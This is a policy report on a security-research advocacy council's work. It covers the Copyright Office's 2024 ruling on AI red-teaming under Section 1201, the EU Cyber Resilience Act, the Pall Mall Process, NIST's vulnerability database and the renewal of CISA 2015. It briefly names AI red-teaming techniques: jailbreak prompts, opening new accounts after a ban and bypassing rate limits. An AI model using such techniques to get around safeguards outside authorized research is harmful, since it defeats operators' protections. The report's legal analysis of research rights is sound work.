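From March 2024, the council had asked the Office either to grant the exemption or to declare that the law did not cover these barriers. Either answer would reduce the risk for researchers. But the two requests were awkward to make together, because the case for an exemption depended on the claim that ordinary testing might violate the law, and the council was also asking the Office to say that it did not.

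It was also risky, because if the Register had accepted the council's view of the barriers but still found too little evidence of harm, researchers would have had no exemption and an official opinion that their methods were illegal.

The council was only partly responsible for the answer they did get. The opponents had argued all along that the barriers fell outside Section 1201. NTIA had also asked for an explicit ruling, and the statute requires the Register to report and comment on NTIA's views. Since 2021, NTIA had complained that neither side in these proceedings has much reason to explore whether the law covers a given technology. The Register also had reason to avoid an unnecessary exemption, since it might imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

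### What researchers can rely on

The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendation, and the final rule took effect on 28 October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the outcome as a plain denial. Geiger and Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, said that AI red-teamers had "cause to celebrate". By their account, the Office had confirmed that using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban and bypassing rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. They conceded that this was not an exemption and that researchers still had no clear safe harbor.

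The council lost its main request and won most of its alternative one, but Geiger and Chopra state the result more firmly than the Register did. She wrote that the law was "unlikely" to apply and tied her findings to the evidence before her. Geiger and Chopra are more cautious in their practical advice, where they write that researchers who receive a threat under Section 1201 "may have legal grounds" to call it bogus.

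An exemption has legal force, whereas the Register's explanation for refusing one is only her reading of the statute. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts must interpret statutes themselves, though they may consider an agency's view. A judge would probably give the Register's view some weight, since it follows earlier court decisions and NTIA agreed with her on accounts and rate limits. But those decisions came from district courts and do not bind other courts, so a researcher can cite the Register in her defense but cannot count on winning.

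Geiger and Chopra warn that Section 1201 probably still bans breaking encryption or other digital locks for AI research that is not about security. For example, the security exemption may not cover a researcher who buys a phone with an encrypted AI model on it and decrypts the model to measure its bias. The Register's findings don't cover her either, because they concern only systems that companies run on their own servers. The council's text could have protected her, because she owns the phone. But the supporters gave no example of research on such devices, and their evidence suggested that research on models anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, was going ahead without difficulty.

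### The 2027 rulemaking

The Register stressed that her refusal was not a judgment on the merits of the research. She suggested that Congress might want to act and invited researchers to return in the next cycle if they could show that Section 1201 was hindering them.

That cycle opened in June 2026, and petitions were due on 24 August. On 28 October the Office announced that it had grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through the full process after opponents objected. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030.

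It is unclear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. The council's own list of its work includes no petition up to mid-November 2026. If one of the classes does cover it, the council can still file supporting evidence by 7 December, and opponents will have until 22 February 2027 to respond. If none does, researchers are unlikely to get an exemption for AI trustworthiness research by this route before October 2030.

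## What does the council do on vulnerability disclosure beyond AI?

Most of the council's filings since 2025 concern ordinary software flaws. They deal more with what happens after someone finds a flaw, especially who else learns about it and how soon, than with whether researchers may look for flaws. The longest-running dispute is over a European law. The council published its first recommendations on that law in March 2023, a month before its public launch.

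### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "practically all information technology products" sold in the EU (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*). It applies wherever the manufacturer is based. Since 11 September 2026, it has also required manufacturers to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. Before then, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

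A manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification, and it must send a final report within 14 days of making a fix available. The reports go to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That team must normally forward them to its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold, through a platform managed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

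The council objects that a manufacturer can rarely fix a flaw within a day, so many governments will hold details of unfixed flaws. An attacker could steal the details, or a government could use them for spying. More than 50 security experts made a similar argument in an open letter in October 2023 (R Street Institute, *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements*). They pointed out that well-protected organizations have lost government-held vulnerabilities before, and that a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. ISPAB, a board that advises the US government on information security, also warned that early reporting could increase the risk.

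EU lawmakers wrote in the act's preamble that most of these products are sold across the EU, so a flaw that attackers are exploiting in one country threatens the others. They wanted early reporting so that the national teams would know about such flaws and could protect essential services. Attackers already have an exploited flaw, so keeping it from the authorities mainly disadvantages defenders.

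Suppose a Finnish company sells a home router throughout the EU. On the morning of 1 October, it learns that criminals are using a flaw in the router to enter home networks. It must warn the Finnish team by the morning of 2 October and send the fuller notification by the morning of 4 October. Its engineers release a patch on 26 October, so the final report is due by 9 November. The authorities therefore know about the flaw for about 24 days before the router's owners can patch it.

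According to EFF, the experts' letter asked the EU either to drop the duty or to let manufacturers report within 72 hours after a patch. The Finnish team might then have heard nothing until 29 October. With the early warning, it can tell people to turn off the vulnerable feature or unplug the router while they wait for a patch. This first report gives one team information that criminals already have, so the council's objection to it is weaker than its objection to forwarding. Up to 26 other countries may receive the forwarded details, and any of them could leak or misuse them.

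The final act addressed some of the objections. In Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Vulnerability Management Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, Geiger and Alex Botting list three changes that they attribute partly to the Center's efforts, including the council's:

- flaws found by good-faith researchers do not have to be reported (though the duty presumably applies once attackers exploit the same flaw)
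- the 24-hour warning needs less detail
- national teams have more freedom to delay forwarding a report

The council was one of many objectors, so it is hard to say how much of this it achieved.

By November 2025 the council had stopped arguing about whether manufacturers should report and wanted the European Commission to broaden its draft rules on when a national team may delay forwarding a report. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition, HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act on Delaying Dissemination* summarizes the council's comments. One ground for delay was that a fix or other safeguard would be available within 72 hours. The council asked for more flexibility because manufacturers often need longer to develop and test one. The Finnish team could not have used this ground on 2 October if the patch was the only remedy.

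Another ground for delay was that a report contained enough information for someone to build an attack. The council wanted the authorities to interpret this ground broadly, which would help the router company. It also supported delay where a team had learned of the flaw through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the manufacturer agree on when to publish. In a separate filing, HackerOne (2025) thanked the Commission for the same provision.

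The council was still worried about spying. It told the Commission that most member states have no law or formal policy on how their governments may keep or use vulnerability information, and it asked for limits and oversight. The request is reasonable even if one favors early reporting, because a national team can warn the public without giving the details to an intelligence agency.

In April 2026, three years after opposing part of the law, the council commented on the Commission's draft guidance for applying it. According to Steptoe's *CRA Countdown*, the guidance explains how companies should meet their everyday duties on incident reporting and vulnerability management.

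Other parts of the act are close to what the council wants. Manufacturers must have a coordinated disclosure policy and give users a contact point for reporting flaws. The act also encourages manufacturers to consider bug bounties, which is good for researchers and for council members that run bounty platforms. It urges member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt researchers from civil liability, but requires neither.

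### The Pall Mall Process

Governments also buy flaws, along with tools for exploiting them. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process at a conference in London in February 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools such as Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. Many countries have used such tools to violate human rights, according to RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities*.

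The process covers far more than spyware. It addresses "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which Lawfare describes as tools and services that can get into a device or network remotely without authorization. A penetration tester's software fits this description because it would work even without the client's permission. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers a complete ban on commercial hacking tools untenable, partly because legitimate researchers often use the same tools.

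Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counts vulnerability research and exploit development among these capabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and researchers often write one to prove to a manufacturer that the flaw is real. If a country restricted the export of exploits and made no exception for defensive work, a researcher there might have to apply for a license before sending that proof to a manufacturer abroad.

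The council took part in the Pall Mall Process's first consultation, which closed in October 2024, and was still filing comments in September 2026. It mainly asked governments to distinguish ethical hacking from malicious intrusion and aim their controls at the latter. It also wanted limits on governments themselves. In late 2025, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Next Phase of Pall Mall Process Begins on Governance of Hacking Tools* criticized the process for not banning purchases of high-risk spyware and for not requiring governments to tell a vendor when they buy or exploit a zero-day, a flaw the vendor does not yet know about.

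The main result so far is *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), from the UK government. Twenty-five states, including the United States, had signed up by late April 2025, and the total later rose to 27. The code is voluntary and subject to each country's own laws.

The Center says the council helped ensure that the code recognizes penetration testing, red teaming, coordinated disclosure and bug bounties as "lawful and beneficial". The code supports only part of this claim. It acknowledges that good-faith research, coordinated disclosure and penetration testing can benefit security. Red teaming and bug bounties appear only in a later clause, which asks states to define legitimate use of hacking tools in cybersecurity and gives all four activities as examples. The code does not declare any of them lawful. A state could follow this clause with a narrow definition. The clause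 also refers to "existing protections" for researchers but does not ask for new ones.

The Center also says that the code includes the council's recommendations for a more consistent global approach. The matching language is weak, because states are only to explore ways to share good practice and to coordinate standards for security professionals, including independent researchers.

The claim that the wording on ethical hacking "directly reflects" the council's efforts is harder to check. Participants in the process had already recognized a need for "legitimate and responsible development and use" in its founding declaration, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), which they agreed to in February 2024, months before the council's first filing. The council may have helped get particular activities named, but it did not introduce the idea that some uses are legitimate.

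The Center is right that the code neither tells states to notify vendors of flaws they discover nor bans spyware purchases. The code does ask states to define a process for deciding what to do about those flaws, and it suggests excluding irresponsible suppliers from government contracts.

The Center fears that "researcher controls" could lead to restrictive licensing, but its warning needs more qualification. States that follow the clause would explore controls only on researchers who contract with governments. Under another clause, export controls should not "hinder legitimate cybersecurity activity". A government could still go further, but the code does not encourage licensing researchers in general.

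Under the code, states also promise to look for ways to protect independent threat researchers from "intimidatory litigation", meaning lawsuits brought to frighten them. This promise, which the Center's account leaves out, is closer to the council's original purpose than some of the successes the council claims, but it too only commits states to explore options.

The process has since turned to guidelines for industry. These could affect the council's members more directly than the code for states, because the consultation covered how companies and researchers should check their customers and suppliers.

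### The National Vulnerability Database

Once a flaw is public, defenders need to know whether it affects them and how urgent it is. Many rely on the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Newly published flaws receive an identifier in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalog, and NIST's analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected products. A hospital with thousands of devices can use software that reads these entries to find its vulnerable machines and decide which to patch first. If an entry has no product information, the software may miss the flaw even if a researcher reported it properly and the manufacturer released a fix.

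In early 2024 NIST fell far behind on this work. The council responded in a paper on 12 May, blaming "longstanding administrative and technological challenges" for a serious decline in the operations of NIST's vulnerability database. It said the database was on an unsustainable path and urged NIST to modernize it (Livesay, 2024, *Hacking Policy Council advocates for improvements to NIST vulnerability database*).

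The Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits NIST, later found that outsiders had few structured ways to give feedback on the database. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that a 2024 letter from 50 cybersecurity organizations about the backlog went unanswered. The think tank proposed a permanent advisory council and regular figures on the backlog.

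In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to fully analyze every flaw and began to prioritize the most dangerous ones. It cited the volume of submissions, which had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was still growing quickly, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026). Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence, attributed the change to lower staffing and funding. Both explanations can be true, but the remedies differ, since better software will not fully make up for a shortage of analysts.

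AI adds to the problem because it can find flaws faster than people can analyze them. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on rebuilding the database. CyberScoop reported that NIST was concerned about language models finding and exploiting vulnerabilities at scale, and that the agency considered periodic scans and manual repairs increasingly inadequate. The council commented on 13 October, the last day for responses.

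NIST's request included disclosure programs in the new design. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), an article from disclose.io, argued that disclosure should be part of the modernization. Members of disclose.io helped launch the council, but the article is not a statement of the council's position. Disclosure programs could help in practice because the researcher and the manufacturer often know which versions are affected before NIST's analysts do. If they supplied that information in a standard form, the analysts would have less to add. The analysts would still need to check it, since a manufacturer may have reason to understate how serious a flaw is.

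### State prosecutors

In the United States, the council has also tried to reduce legal risk for people who find these flaws. Because the Justice Department's charging policy does not bind state prosecutors, the council urged states to reform their own policies in an August 2023 statement, according to the summary in *Advocacy and Activism*.

The Supreme Court has also narrowed the federal anti-hacking law, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Reason Foundation's *Let the good hackers help* explains that under the decision a person with valid credentials "exceeds authorized access" only by entering files or databases that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they are allowed to see. The decision does not settle what state laws mean, so state courts may read their own statutes more broadly.

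A state can threaten and investigate someone who finds a security flaw. In 2021, a journalist found that a Missouri state website exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 100,000 teachers and other school employees. The governor threatened the journalist, and the governor's office started an investigation into unauthorized computer access, as Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Limits Application of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* recounts.

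The council later held a webinar with the National Association of Attorneys General to explain how good-faith research differs from malicious hacking. Bugcrowd, a council member, says the discussion encouraged states to follow the federal policy, but it doesn't name any state that changed its policy as a result. Progress is likely to be slow because there are 50 states to persuade, and local prosecutors in many of them make their own charging decisions. A policy would also leave state law unchanged, which is why Reason Foundation argues for a safe harbor.

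### The 2015 information-sharing act

In July 2025 the council asked Congress to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September. The act's liability protection covers sharing information about threats, not testing systems, so it benefits researchers mostly indirectly.

In its letter, the council warned that without the act companies might "hesitate to report vulnerabilities", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It also stressed the importance of the act's definitions (Friedman, 2025, *Hacking Policy Council urges lawmakers to reauthorize CISA 2015*), which determine what kinds of information a company can share with legal protection. Another 52 organizations had already made a similar request in May.

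Congress let the act expire and has since renewed it with short extensions. One, signed in February 2026, applied retroactively to the original expiry date and lasted until 30 September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Another extended the act to 11 December 2026, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

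So far there is little sign of the sharp decline in sharing that supporters feared. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Daniel says he has not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from taking part. But the act has been in force for most of the period, and companies could reasonably expect Congress to renew it, so this is a poor test of the council's warning. Daniel also wants Congress to update the definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs.

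A longer renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it. Paul wants it to bar the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defense bill. Only the House version included one at the time, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Unless Congress passes that renewal or another extension by 11 December, the act will lapse again.
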